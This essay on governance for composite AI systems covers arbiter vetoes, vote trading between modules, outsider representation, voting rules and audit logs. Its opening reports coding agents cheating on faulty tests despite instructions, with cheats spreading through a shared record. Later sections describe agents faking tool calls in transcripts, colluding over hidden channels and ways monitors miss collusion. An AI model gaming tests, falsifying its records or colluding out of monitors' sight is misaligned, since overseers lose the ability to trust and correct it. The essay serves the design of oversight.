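Modules can obey every veto and still learn from the plans the arbiter rejected. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Some agents cheated anyway, and an AI reviewer approved only 1 of their 172 cheats. Another 172 agents then saw these cheats in a shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of them (34%) also cheated. In a different experiment by Vaid, 7% of agents working alone on such problems cheated.

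The reviewer and the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model can reliably reject conduct that it engages in itself. The reviewer would presumably have caught most of the copied cheats too. Each plan an arbiter refuses may prompt further attempts, and each attempt is another chance for a mistake. Not every model copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it and always reported the faulty test.

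Vaid's results also suggest that an arbiter should decide on a plan before other modules see it as approved. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author reduced this only to 68%. When an honest agent gave a warning before the cheat was accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterwards. It might also help to keep refused plans out of the shared record, which Vaid leaves for future research. However, modules could then no longer learn from the record what the arbiter will refuse.

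If modules do see a harmful plan succeed, the operator may have to replace them. Among agents given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

### A workable design

These results suggest that the type of action should determine whether it goes to the arbiter. The arbiter would review contracts, large purchases, public statements and changes to systems that others use, along with a random sample of everything else. If review depended on the sponsor's own estimate of the harm, the sponsor could avoid it by underestimating the harm.

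Someone other than the sponsor should estimate the harm to outsiders, using data that the sponsor must supply. The estimate should be a range. If the estimated harm from the supply plan is between 1 and 9, it may exceed the limit of 8, and the arbiter should not approve the plan just because the middle figure, 5, is below the limit.

The operator must also decide what happens when the arbiter does not answer in time. Approving requests by default gives modules a reason to flood the arbiter with them. Modules could also do this unintentionally, as Anthropic's agents did when they swamped the system for submitting jobs. Refusing by default is safer for irreversible actions, but a broken arbiter would then halt important work. Some emergency exception is probably unavoidable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* warns that emergency powers, from the Roman dictator to modern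 constitutions, have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that restrained them weakened. Each exception should therefore apply to one named action and expire soon.

The modules must not be able to overrule the arbiter by vote, because the coalition that passed a plan could then pass it again. The power to overrule the arbiter should belong to a named person who answers for harm to outsiders and does not profit from the plan. A small company may have no such person, and the owner who gains from the trade may also control the arbiter, a problem that no internal veto can solve.

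People cannot review every action, so the operator has to choose which cases to send them. The best candidates are irreversible actions, actions whose estimated harm could fall above or below the limit, plans that would use up most of the remaining allowance, and refusals that a module disputes with new evidence. A person who receives hundreds of routine cases a day is likely to start approving them without reading them.

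#### One arbiter or several

With only one arbiter, a single fault can let every harmful plan through. Adding a second arbiter with its own veto reduces that risk if the two make mistakes independently. If each misses 10% of harmful plans, only 1% get past both. But two arbiters also refuse more good plans. If each wrongly refuses 10% of them, together they refuse 19%.

Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds nothing. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, and the same reasoning applies to a pair of arbiters. He also warns against relying on an extra AI grader during training. If harmful behaviour earns a high reward, training will push models to hide it from the grader or collude with the grader. Rewarding modules for getting plans past the arbiter would create the same pressure, so operators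 should require the arbiter's approval before modules act but never reward modules for obtaining it.

### Bargaining when others know about the veto

Companies that deal with a composite system may learn that it has an arbiter, which affects the terms they can get. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain from being unable to make a concession, because the other side then has no reason to press for it. Robert Putnam developed the idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which deals with international agreements that need approval at home. He called the agreements that would win approval the win-set. A smaller win-set can bring a negotiator better terms, but if it becomes too small, no agreement will be acceptable to both sides.

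Suppose the company and a rival are dividing 100 units of the scarce component. The company would accept 40 or more, and the rival would let it have up to 70. If they split the difference, the company gets 55. Now suppose the arbiter refuses any deal that gives the company less than 50, because hospitals that depend on its products would run short. The possible deals now run from 50 to 70, and splitting the difference gives the company 60. If the arbiter insisted on at least 75, there would be no deal, because the rival won't go above 70.

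A veto that protects the rival's customers has the opposite effect. If the arbiter refuses any deal that gives the company more than 55, possible deals range from 40 to 55, and the company gets only the midpoint, 47.5. The company also can't credibly threaten to hoard components if the rival knows the arbiter would block it. But the rival then has less reason to hoard components in self-defence. Germany before 1914 had no such restraint that its neighbours could rely on, and its threats over Morocco drew them closer together.

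These effects depend on whether the other side believes the veto exists. A sales module could gain by inventing a veto that rules out concessions, so the other side has good reason to be sceptical. A company that wants others to rely on its arbiter would have to publish the arbiter's rules and let an independent party confirm that the arbiter enforces them.

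## Giving weight to those who bear the cost

An arbiter leaves the modules' votes unchanged and protects outsiders only if the operator wants it to. Another approach is to give the people and modules who bear the burden of a plan some power over whether it passes. This is the design counterpart of empowering diffuse interests, and Mansfield and Snyder gave the reasoning for it in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002). In a mature democracy, a logroll that burdens the public usually meets strong opposition because the affected taxpayers, consumers and conscripts have the power to resist it.

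### Why scattered losses count for little

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why people in large groups rarely defend a shared interest. Suppose the outsiders' loss of 5 from the sales plan falls evenly on 1,000 customers of the rival firm, or 0.005 each. One good complaint would stop the plan, but making it would take time and trouble worth 0.1. The customers as a group would gain 50 times that, yet any customer who complained would end up 0.095 worse off. With these numbers, a customer has a reason to act alone only if fewer than 50 people share the loss, whereas a single firm that bore all of it would complain at once.

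Agreeing to split the cost does not solve the problem, because a customer who pays nothing benefits just as much. Olson concluded that large groups seldom organise unless they can compel people to contribute or offer members something others do not get. The sales module does not face this problem, because it alone receives its gain of 10.

The outsiders in the two-plan example are worse off than Olson's large groups. A taxpayer who manages to organise with others can at least vote against the government, but the rival's customers have no vote in the company's system however well they organise. The reliability module has a vote and a large stake, but still loses by two to one. A remedy therefore has to include those who are absent and also keep them from being outvoted.

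### A module that speaks for non-parties

The operator could add a fourth module that represents outsiders, with a payoff of −5 from each plan. If two votes are still enough to pass a plan, the new module changes nothing. If a plan now needs three votes out of four, sales and supply are one vote short and both plans fail.

The traders could then try to win a third vote. They gain 12 between them, which is too little to offset the 16 that reliability would lose if both plans passed, but enough to offset the new module's loss of 10. If the module can accept a bigger budget or a favour for itself, the traders can give it 10 in exchange for its vote and keep 2, while outsiders still lose 10. Requiring any compensation to go to the outsiders would protect them, but reliability would still lose 16. It is safer to let the module object and vote but not bargain.

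#### What it should optimise

Rewarding the module for blocking plans would make it oppose good ones as well. Its score should depend on how accurately it predicts a plan's effects on outsiders, including any benefits. For example, the sales campaign might lower prices for some customers while harming the rival.

Outsiders' interests can also conflict. If the rival loses 8 from a plan and customers gain 3, the module's total is −5, which hides the conflict and the size of the rival's loss. The module should therefore report each group's gain or loss separately. The operator could also limit the harm to any one group, so that many small gains cannot outweigh a severe loss.

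Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, tested limits of this kind in simulated meetings about bus routes. They drew eight participants at a time from a pool of 64 invented residents, and varied whether the meeting favoured groups such as affluent car owners or people who depended on buses. A language model played the residents, who criticised and voted on each proposal. In some runs, a plan also had to win enough support, leave few passengers unserved, and keep any group's costs or service from differing too much from the average.

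On a network of 15 stops, the tests made the results depend less on who attended, without changing the average result. On a network of 30 stops, few plans passed, so the limits need adjusting for each problem. A plan that harmed every group equally would pass the third test, so a limit meant to protect outsiders should restrict the harm itself.

Cho and Wu also ran meetings in which the planner could not revise a route after hearing objections. In those meetings, it made no difference who attended. A module that represents outsiders may likewise have no effect unless a procedure requires the sponsor to respond to its objections.

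#### How it learns what outsiders want

The best way to learn what outsiders want is to ask them. The module could use surveys, complaints and consultations, and compare its predictions with what happened after earlier plans. But the system may have to decide before anyone can consult the people affected, and some of them may be hard to identify.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried using a language model to fill such gaps. While 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable, a tool that processed their conversation invented people who were absent but might be affected by the decisions. One was a local business owner who objected that the students had ignored the cost to small firms. Two of the questions the students later recommended for an expert panel were about small businesses, so the tool influenced the discussion. However, the study had no comparison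 group, and participants found some of the tool's output too general. One warned that it could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for them.

That warning applies even more to a module with a vote, because the operator might treat its approval as the outsiders' consent. Fulay and Roy note that language models tend to predict minorities' opinions less accurately. The module may therefore be least reliable for the people who most need it.

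Using several modules to represent different groups may add less variety than it seems to. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five language-model agents, on 12 topics that human citizens' assemblies had considered. Measured by the average distance between members' survey answers, the agent groups were about a third as diverse as the human ones. Discussion usually brings people's views closer together, but it moved the agents' views further apart, and giving the agents different personas did not restore the human pattern.

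The agents' discussions were nevertheless about as respectful and well argued as human ones. An operator who reads a courteous exchange between the modules for customers, rivals and hospitals could easily assume it covered the range of real opinion. Flechtner recommends using language models to support human reasoning on such questions, rather than as independent participants. For a composite system, that means letting the module prepare the outsiders' case but asking real outsiders to check it when the stakes are high.

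#### How the other modules can defeat it

A module can have accurate information about what outsiders want and still fail to defend their interests. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Mohaddes, 2026) cites studies in which debating agents gave in to peer pressure or lapsed into flattering agreement. The module should therefore record its position before it sees how the others intend to vote. The other modules can also stop sending it messages, as Shen and colleagues' consultancy agents did to agents that objected. To prevent this, the software can block a vote until the module's assessment is attached to the plan.

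Even an equal vote may not protect those who bear the cost. In the three-agent run of *LLM Economist*, two agents kept electing each other, although the third had an equal vote and the candidates published their reasoning and proposed tax rates before each election. The two allies kept their utility at around 8,000, while the third agent's was roughly 6,000.

In another run, with 100 agents, the office changed hands almost every tax year. Welfare jumped when an exceptionally good policy won and drifted when a poor one did. Two allies are enough to control a group of three indefinitely, but a group of 100 takes 51. The runs also differed in other ways, and each is a single example, so they do not establish that larger groups are safer. They do show that a stable majority can outvote the same agent every time, even when that agent has a vote and knows exactly what the majority proposes.

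### Raising the voting threshold

Requiring more votes makes it harder to ignore the people who lose from a decision. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock compare two costs that a person can expect from a voting rule. External costs are the harm that others' decisions may do to her, whether or not she has a vote. They fall as a decision requires more people's agreement, and reach zero for voters when everyone must agree. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. There is no particular reason for that rule to be a simple majority, and decisions that could do great harm justify a higher threshold.

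The two-plan example follows the same pattern. If one vote were enough, sales and supply could each pass its own plan without a deal. If two are required, they have to trade votes, and if three are required, they also need reliability's vote.

The possibility of deals strengthens the case for a high threshold. In *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, Charroin and Vanberg (2024) simulated committees whose members each assigned every project a random value between −2 and 2. If members vote sincerely, majority rule is clearly better than unanimity, which rejects nearly everything, including many projects that would do more good than harm. Charroin and Vanberg then let members make whatever deals benefited them most, regardless of the effect on others. The table gives the average payoff relative to unanimity without deals.

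| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters, no deals | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Three voters, deals over 18 projects | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| Five voters, no deals | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Five voters, deals over 18 projects | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Deals lowered payoffs under majority rule, where a coalition can pass its losses to everyone else, and raised them under unanimity, where nobody has to accept a loss. Among the numbers of projects tested, unanimity first gave higher payoffs than majority rule at 9 projects with three voters and at 12 with five. A composite system may take hundreds of decisions, and its modules may find deals quickly, so it could easily pass that point.

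Human voters harmed one another less than the simulated ones did. Charroin and Vanberg had 144 people vote in groups of three, half of them under each rule, negotiating by chat. Under majority rule, they made about 45% of the predicted deals that would raise the group's total, but only 22% of those that would lower it. Some also broke promises at the last moment, which made others wary of trading. Modules might not share the participants' reluctance to harm one another, so the operator should not count on it.

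The experiment also gives some idea of the time and effort that unanimity requires. Under unanimity, participants wrote almost 80% more lines of chat than under majority rule and took an average of 87 seconds to confirm their votes, compared with 61. Even so, groups that needed unanimity approved nothing in 24% of cases. They passed 59% of the projects with a positive total value and 22% of those with a negative total, compared with 77% and 36% under majority rule.

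#### Unanimity with side payments

A unanimity rule blocks many good plans because anyone who would lose even a little can veto a large gain. Letting the winners pay the losers fixes this. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) studies agents who must all agree before they can replace a default option, and who can sign enforceable contracts to share the gains. In one example, a change would benefit one of five agents by 8, leave three others worse off by a total of 4, and not affect the fifth. The winner pays the three losers a total of 4, everyone agrees, and the winner is still 4 better off.

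Kavner proves that there is always an agreement of this kind that no group of agents can profitably overturn, and that it always selects the option with the highest total payoff for the voters. This total excludes payoffs to non-voters. In the two-plan example, the traders can offer at most 12, their combined gain. The table compares this with what they would have to pay for both plans.

| Version | Needed for reliability | Needed for outsiders | Result if only the modules must agree | Result if outsiders must agree too |
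|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 10 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reliability loses 5 per plan | 10 | 10 | Passes | Blocked |
| Both lose 1 per plan | 2 | 2 | Passes | Passes |

In the second version, sales and supply pay reliability 10, keep 2, and win a unanimous vote for plans that leave outsiders 10 worse off. Unanimity could even make the decision look more legitimate. If outsiders have a representative who can also refuse, the rule gives the right answer in all three versions, provided the compensation reaches the people who are harmed.

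The operator should not let modules make enforceable contracts under majority rule, because the contracts would guarantee harmful vote trades. Such contracts are safe only if every party that could lose has to sign.

Requiring every module's consent also lets each one hold out for more. In the third version, the reliability module loses only 2 but could refuse to sign until it received most of the remaining gain. Kavner acknowledges that an agent might reject a slightly beneficial deal to force a better one, and leaves this for future work. A time limit on negotiations would reduce delay, though modules could still bluff until the deadline.

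A high threshold also protects whatever the system is already doing. If both aggressive plans were under way and cancelling them required unanimity, sales and supply could keep them going. The operator should therefore require broad agreement to continue a harmful action as well as to start one.

### Charging supporters for the harm

The operator can also leave the voters unchanged, estimate the harm a plan does to non-parties, and deduct some share of that harm from the scores of the modules that support the plan. Economists call this kind of penalty a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others.

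In the original example, the two plans cost reliability 16 and outsiders 10, a total of 26. If the supporters bear a share s of that harm, the trade is worth

12 − 26s

to them together. It stops paying once they bear more than 12 of the 26, or about 46%. When reliability loses 5 per plan, the harm is 20 and the share has to exceed 60%. In the beneficial version, the harm is only 4, so the traders can pay for all of it and keep 8.

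Unlike a penalty for trading, this charge does not require anyone to detect a deal. It also discourages honest bargains less. For example, the compromise in which sales lowers its delivery promise leaves reliability worse off by 1. If sales and supply are each charged half of that loss, their gains fall from 5 and 1 to 4.5 and 0.5, and both still vote yes.

When the charge is split among all supporters and a plan has more votes than it needs, each supporter would prefer to vote no and leave the charge to the others. If enough of them do so, a good plan fails. Charging only the sponsor avoids this. At the full rate, sales would be charged 13 for a plan that brings it 10, so it would have no reason to propose the plan.

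#### Errors in the estimate

In the example, a full charge gives the right result in all three versions as long as the estimate is between 60% of the true harm and three times the true harm. This range is wide because the gains and harms in the example are far apart. If a trade gained its supporters 12 and harmed others by 13, an estimate only 8% too low would let the trade pass.

Errors in the operator's harm estimates are also unlikely to stay random once modules can choose among plans. A module that drafts twenty versions of a campaign and submits the most profitable will tend to pick one whose harm the operator has underestimated. The charge may therefore be too low on the plans that modules propose, even if the estimates are accurate on average. To compensate, the operator can set the rate somewhat above 100%, or correct the charge after learning what harm the plan did.

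Waiting for the results gives better information, but by then the module that supported the plan may no longer exist or may have lost its memory of the decision. A deposit based on the upper end of the estimated harm, with a refund if the harm turns out smaller, would give the module a reason to be careful when it votes. As with the arbiter, the estimate should not come from the sponsor. It also should not come from anyone who receives the payment, since they gain from a high estimate.

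Deducting from a module's score also doesn't compensate anyone. To protect outsiders better than the veto alone does, the company has to pay them real money. Because a harmful proposal can go ahead whenever its supporters can cover the charge, the operator still needs the arbiter's veto for harm that money cannot repair.

### Letting votes register how much is at stake

A majority can outvote people who face a large loss because every vote counts the same. Under storable votes, a system that Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, each voter has a stock of votes to spread over several decisions. Voters can save votes on matters they consider minor and use them where they care more, without having to trade votes with anyone.

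Suppose each of the three modules has two votes to divide between the two plans. Sales spends both on its own plan, and supply does the same. If reliability casts one vote against each plan, both pass by two to one. If it casts both against one plan, that plan ties and, assuming ties fail, is rejected, but the other passes unopposed. Either way, at least one harmful plan passes without any deal. Storable votes let each module achieve alone much of what would otherwise have required a trade.

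A fourth module for outsiders, with two votes of its own, would let the opponents defeat both plans by tying the vote. But it could defeat the beneficial versions in the same way, even though outsiders and reliability would lose only 1 from each. Because every module has the same number of votes, the way a module divides them can show which decision matters more to it, but not whether a decision matters more to it than to another module.

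Giving more votes to those with more at stake would correct this. A moral parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom described in 2009 and developed with Toby Ord, uses a similar principle to make decisions when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory receives delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. In a composite system, delegates could represent the affected groups in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose.

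For the original sales plan, sales would have 10 votes, supply 4, reliability 8 and outsiders 5, so the plan fails by 17 votes to 10. The beneficial version passes by 10 to 6. Both results are correct, but they depend on the delegates voting sincerely. If supply votes for the original sales plan in return for support for its own plan, the sales plan passes by 14 to 13.

Modules can still trade votes when votes are weighted by intensity, and a moral parliament encourages such trades because its delegates reach compromises by bargaining. Modules would also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes to get more votes. An operator who knows the true stakes well enough to assign the votes could instead add up the gains and losses, which no trade can change. Intensity voting is more useful when the stakes are uncertain and the modules know more about them than the operator does, but it then needs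 the same limits on promises and bundles as ordinary voting.

### When half-measures make things worse

Widening participation can increase aggression if it stops too soon. Mansfield and Snyder studied states' wars from 1816 to 1992 and distinguished two kinds of regime change over the preceding five years. In a partial transition, an autocracy became a mixed regime, with some democratic features. In a complete transition, an autocracy or a mixed regime became a full democracy. They also used a scale from 0 to 10, on which the average was 5.6, to measure how firmly central institutions held authority and regulated political competition. The table gives the predicted chance that a state other than a major power would enter a new war in a given year.

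| Strength of central institutions | After a partial transition | After a complete transition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The difference is large where institutions are weak and disappears where they are of about average strength. Mansfield and Snyder explain that a partial transition weakens the old central authority before ordinary voters have gained the power to replace it. With little restraint from either, powerful interest groups logroll more freely. They also need popular support, which they often seek by exaggerating foreign threats, and rival politicians may then make even stronger appeals.

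Chile, for example, extended the vote to all men with property in 1874. Five years later, during a dispute with Bolivia over taxes on nitrate companies, mining companies planted pro-war stories in the press to win over this larger electorate. The opposition called the president's foreign policy cowardly. He had hoped to avoid a war, but he declared one to stay in office.

The statistical evidence is disputed. Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, find very few cases in which a partial democratiser with weak institutions took part in a war. The relationship depends entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Mansfield and Snyder's result survived when they excluded the years of the two world wars and the Korean War, but this does not address the objection, because the Ottoman wars came earlier. The figure of 11.3% therefore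 deserves little confidence. Mansfield and Snyder's account of how interest groups exploit a partial opening remains plausible, though it rests more on cases such as Chile and Germany than on the statistics.

The two-plan example can reproduce that mechanism. Suppose the operator responds to complaints by giving a seat to the best-organised outsider, a delivery company, and raises the threshold to three votes out of four. The delivery company also has an aggressive plan. Under each of the three plans, the sponsor gains 10, each of the other two sponsors loses 4, reliability loses 8 and the remaining outsiders lose 5. If the delivery company joins the logroll and the three sponsors support each other, all three plans pass and each sponsor gains 10 − 8 = 2. Reliability now loses 24 instead of 16, the remaining outsiders lose 15 instead of 10, and the total falls from −14 to −33.

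A charge that is too low does not deter the supporters. At 30% of the harm, it takes 7.8 from them but leaves them a gain of 4.2, so they go ahead with both plans. The operator may wrongly assume that the charge has solved the problem and stop looking for others.

Mansfield and Snyder argue that mass participation is most dangerous when it grows before the institutions that regulate it are in place. It makes sense to set up the rules first in a composite system too. Before adding a seat, the operator should decide who estimates harm, how an objection reaches the vote and what share of the harm supporters must bear. The first new seat should then go to a representative of the scattered losers, who has no plan to trade votes, rather than to the outsider who has complained most effectively.

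## Records of bargaining between modules, and who may read them

A bargaining record is a log of the offers, promises, votes and reasons that modules exchange. It can provide the evidence needed to penalise vote trading, which an arbiter or a representative voting against the plan might otherwise not detect. But modules that trade votes can also use the record to check that their partners keep their promises, so the operator has to decide who may read each part.

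### What the record should contain

The record needs to include each module's offers and conditional promises, its votes and its reasons for them, later changes of position, and its tool calls (the commands it uses to act). It should also include every version of a plan, because an overseer who has only the final version may mistake a compromise for a logroll.

Each module should also file an estimate of what every plan is worth to it before bargaining begins, when it has less reason to distort the figure. The supply module could still prepare for a trade by reporting the sales plan as worth +1 to it instead of −4. The operator can test that estimate on a copy of the module that has nothing to trade, and can later compare it with the plan's results.

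An append-only log lets software add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry usually includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. Editing an old entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator who controls the whole log could recompute every code, so the software should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, especially when the operator profits from the modules' trade.

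Such a log also preserves any false entries written to it. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, according to an investigation cited by Luo and colleagues. Luo and colleagues recommend keeping evidence where agents cannot reach it, for example by having tools sign their outputs. The software that runs a tool should therefore write the log entry, not the module that calls the tool.

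Automatic checks on the record can also be too strict. In PROVE, Luo and colleagues' method for training agents to demand evidence, a program checks whether an agent has received its partner's work log. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and looks for exact matches for at least 99% of them in the partner's messages. When messages were long enough to carry the log, 36.4% of the trained agents' acceptances that the program counted as unverified came after a complete log in a slightly different format, so a penalty for these would have punished agents that had the evidence.

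### How a trade appears in the record

Suppose the modules vote on the sales plan on Tuesday and on the supply plan on Wednesday. A trade might leave these entries:

| Day | Module | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Supply | Estimates that the sales plan is worth −4 to it |
| Monday | Sales | Estimates that the supply plan is worth −4 to it |
| Tuesday | Sales | Offers to back the supply plan if supply backs the sales plan |
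| Tuesday | Supply | Votes for the sales plan, citing "wider market reach" |
| Wednesday | Sales | Votes for the supply plan, citing "security of supply" |

The offer is the clearest evidence of a trade, but the votes are evidence too, because each module voted against its own estimate and to the other's benefit. Supply's vote is already suspicious on Tuesday, before sales votes in return. The stated reasons deserve little weight because neither explains why the estimate was wrong. If supply had voted this way because of new evidence, the log should contain that evidence and a revised estimate from before the vote.

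If the modules had reached an honest compromise, sales would have filed a new version of its plan with a lower delivery promise, and supply's recorded estimate would have risen from −4 to +1. If both modules had misjudged the original plans, their recorded estimates would have been positive and consistent with their votes.

#### Separating trades from coincidence

One pair of odd votes proves little, since modules also make mistakes when they vote. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* deals with this problem in a study of more than 9 million votes cast in the US Congress over 40 years. It uses lopsided votes, where members have little reason to trade, to estimate each member's political position. It then searches votes decided by a margin of five or fewer for members who unexpectedly voted yes on a colleague's bill, and checks whether the colleague did the same for them. Its logrolling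 index is

(t − t₀) / (1 − t₀)

where t measures how often members returned such votes and t₀ is the average value of t in simulations where the unexpected votes are random. An index of 0 means that members returned favours no more often than chance would produce.

The index averaged 0.019 in the Senate and 0.008 in the House, both small but reliably above zero. The suspected trades involved 810 votes in the Senate and 4,114 in the House, less than 0.1% of the votes in each chamber. The method can show that members return favours more often than chance, but not that any particular pair of votes was a trade. Possible exchanges between senators were 4.8 years apart on average, so a search limited to recent votes could miss many of them.

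The operator of a composite system can use the modules' own estimates instead of inferring their positions. Suppose sales and supply each vote against their estimates by mistake 5% of the time, independently. They would both do so in each other's favour in 0.25% of pairs of plans. The probability of this happening by chance at least four times in 40 pairs is about three in a million.

That calculation assumes that the modules make mistakes independently. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, four or more cases in 40 would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The operator should measure how often copies make the same mistake when they have nothing to trade, and use that rate as the benchmark.

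### Who may read it

An overseer who reads the record can deter trades, but modules that read it can use it to enforce them. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* points out that members of Congress can see from published votes whether a partner kept a bargain. If votes were secret, a member could promise a vote, break the promise and deny it.

Secrecy has to be compulsory to have this effect. Thomas Schelling observed that a mandatory secret ballot frustrates a voter who would like to sell his vote, because he cannot prove how he voted. A module should also have no receipt to show a partner, such as a signed copy of its ballot. Until 1988, Italy's Chamber of Deputies took its final votes on bills in secret, and governments repeatedly lost because their own deputies broke ranks. Secrecy made it as easy for deputies to break useful agreements as harmful ones.

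The Danish concrete market provides a warning about publishing too much. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They considered whether a business upturn or a capacity shortage could explain the rise, and concluded that publication had probably weakened competition by showing each firm what its rivals charged. Logrolls, like price agreements, depend on noticing when a partner cheats.

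Openness can also discourage honest compromise. In David Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), representatives who bargain in public have a reason to take hard positions to prove their loyalty to the people they represent. They compromise more easily in private, but are then harder for those people to hold to account. If the head of a supply department rated her module by reading its negotiations, the module might refuse the compromise worth +1 to look tough. The overseer should look for traded votes and harm to others, not reward modules for bargaining hard.

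When a parliament publishes its votes, both constituents and fellow legislators can see them. The operator of a composite system can let overseers read everything while limiting modules to what they need. This is one of the clearest advantages that machines have over the states Snyder studied.

But hiding deals from all the other modules would also hide them from the victims. Reliability cannot object to a deal, or offer sales a better one, if it does not know the deal exists. An experiment in *Colosseum* suggests that telling the other modules can help. Two agents in a group shared a private channel while the group divided up software tasks. In some runs, a monitor read the channel and posted any private coordination it found to a board that everyone could see. Over 40 paired runs, the two agents' average advantage over the rest fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

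The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 6.1. The monitor was also instructed to flag any private agreement about tasks, even one that affected no one else, so it would have reported harmless coordination too. An overseer should first check who would lose from a deal and then inform them.

Modules also need access to shared facts. In another *Colosseum* experiment, some agents spread a false claim about when a colleague was available for meetings. Agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases when they had only each other's messages, and in none of 40 when they could also see an unalterable record of the colleague's availability. Modules with such a record can check what a sponsor's plan involves instead of relying on the sponsor's description.

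Taken together, this evidence supports different rules for different parts of the record:

| Part of the record | Overseer | Other modules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and forecasts behind a plan | Always | Always |
| Modules' estimates of their own payoffs | Always | Never |
| Offers and promises | Always | When a deal would harm them |
| Individual votes | Always | Never |
| Result | Always | Whether the plan goes ahead, but not the count |

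The overseer can pass objections to a plan's sponsor without naming the modules that raised them. A module that represents outsiders and is not allowed to bargain could safely read everything, because it has no trade to enforce.

### When secrecy fails

In the two-plan example, secret voting would hide almost nothing. If sales votes for its own plan and the plan fails, both other modules must have voted no, so sales can infer that supply broke its promise. If the plan passes, supply almost certainly kept its promise, because reliability would lose 8 under the plan and so had reason to vote no. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes the general problem. Two of three voters can work out the third's vote by combining what they know, and a unanimous result reveals everybody's vote.

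A module that breaks a deal is harder to identify in a larger committee. Suppose a plan needs three votes out of five, and its sponsor has promises from two partners. If the plan fails, the sponsor can infer that at least one partner broke the deal, but not which one. A partner that kept its promise can infer that the other did not, but cannot prove it, because the other can make the same accusation.

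The sponsor could respond by refusing to trade with either partner again. With five modules, each of the three traders gains only 2 from the deal. A trader that votes against both partners' plans saves 8 now, 4 on each plan, and gives up 2 in every later round. The threat works only if the chance of another round is at least 80%, compared with 40% for the two traders in the original example. Most of that difference comes from the smaller gain rather than from secrecy, but secrecy also means the sponsor may punish a partner that did nothing wrong.

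An operator with only three modules can make failure harder to interpret by combining the vote with the arbiter's decision and announcing only whether a plan goes ahead. If the arbiter refuses three plans in ten regardless of the vote, the sales module can't be sure that the supply module caused the failure. The drawback is that the sales module also can't tell what it would have to change to get the plan approved.

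Secret voting does not protect against payments that depend on the result. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023) analyses committees whose members make enforceable promises to pay each other if the committee reaches a particular decision. Sales could promise supply 5 if the sales plan passes. Supply has the deciding vote, so it gains a net 1 by voting yes, and sales does not need to see the ballot. The operator would have to block the payment itself, which is easier if every budget transfer goes through an account the overseer can see.

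### How much detection is enough

Monitoring can deter a trade even if it misses most of them. Suppose an overseer detects a trade with probability p before the plans take effect, cancels both plans and makes each trader pay F. Each trader then expects

6(1 − p) − pF

and the trade stops paying when

p > 6 / (6 + F)

If F is 24, the overseer needs to detect just over 20% of trades. If F is zero, it has to detect every trade, as with the arbiter's veto.

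An overseer who finds the trade after the plans have taken effect can't take back the gain of 6, so the threshold rises to 6/F. As with other penalties, false alarms limit how high F can go, because supply will accept the honest compromise only when the chance of a false alarm is below 1/(1 + F).

| Cost to each trader (F) | Detection needed before plans start | Detection needed afterwards | False alarms supply will tolerate |
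|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 14% |
| 12 | 33% | 50% | 8% |
| 24 | 20% | 25% | 4% |
| 54 | 10% | 11% | 2% |

If the penalty is high, late detection deters the traders almost as well as early detection, but it is much worse for outsiders, who have already lost 10 by the time the trade is detected.

The formula also assumes that modules respond to the expected penalty. No value of F will deter a module that trades out of habit or has no information that anyone reads the record. The operator should tell the modules that the record exists and what the overseer looks for.

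### What monitors can detect

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested monitors on committees of three to eight agents. The agents talked for four rounds and then chose between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, at least one agent had secret instructions to steer the group to the other option. When there were several such agents, they shared a channel that the monitors could not see.

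Monitors detected the colluders mainly by their votes. Mohsin and Rahman measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random colluding group as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A rule that flagged any group in which someone voted for the wrong option scored 0.990. Language models that read the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued openly for the wrong option before the vote, so those discussions contained little evidence of collusion.

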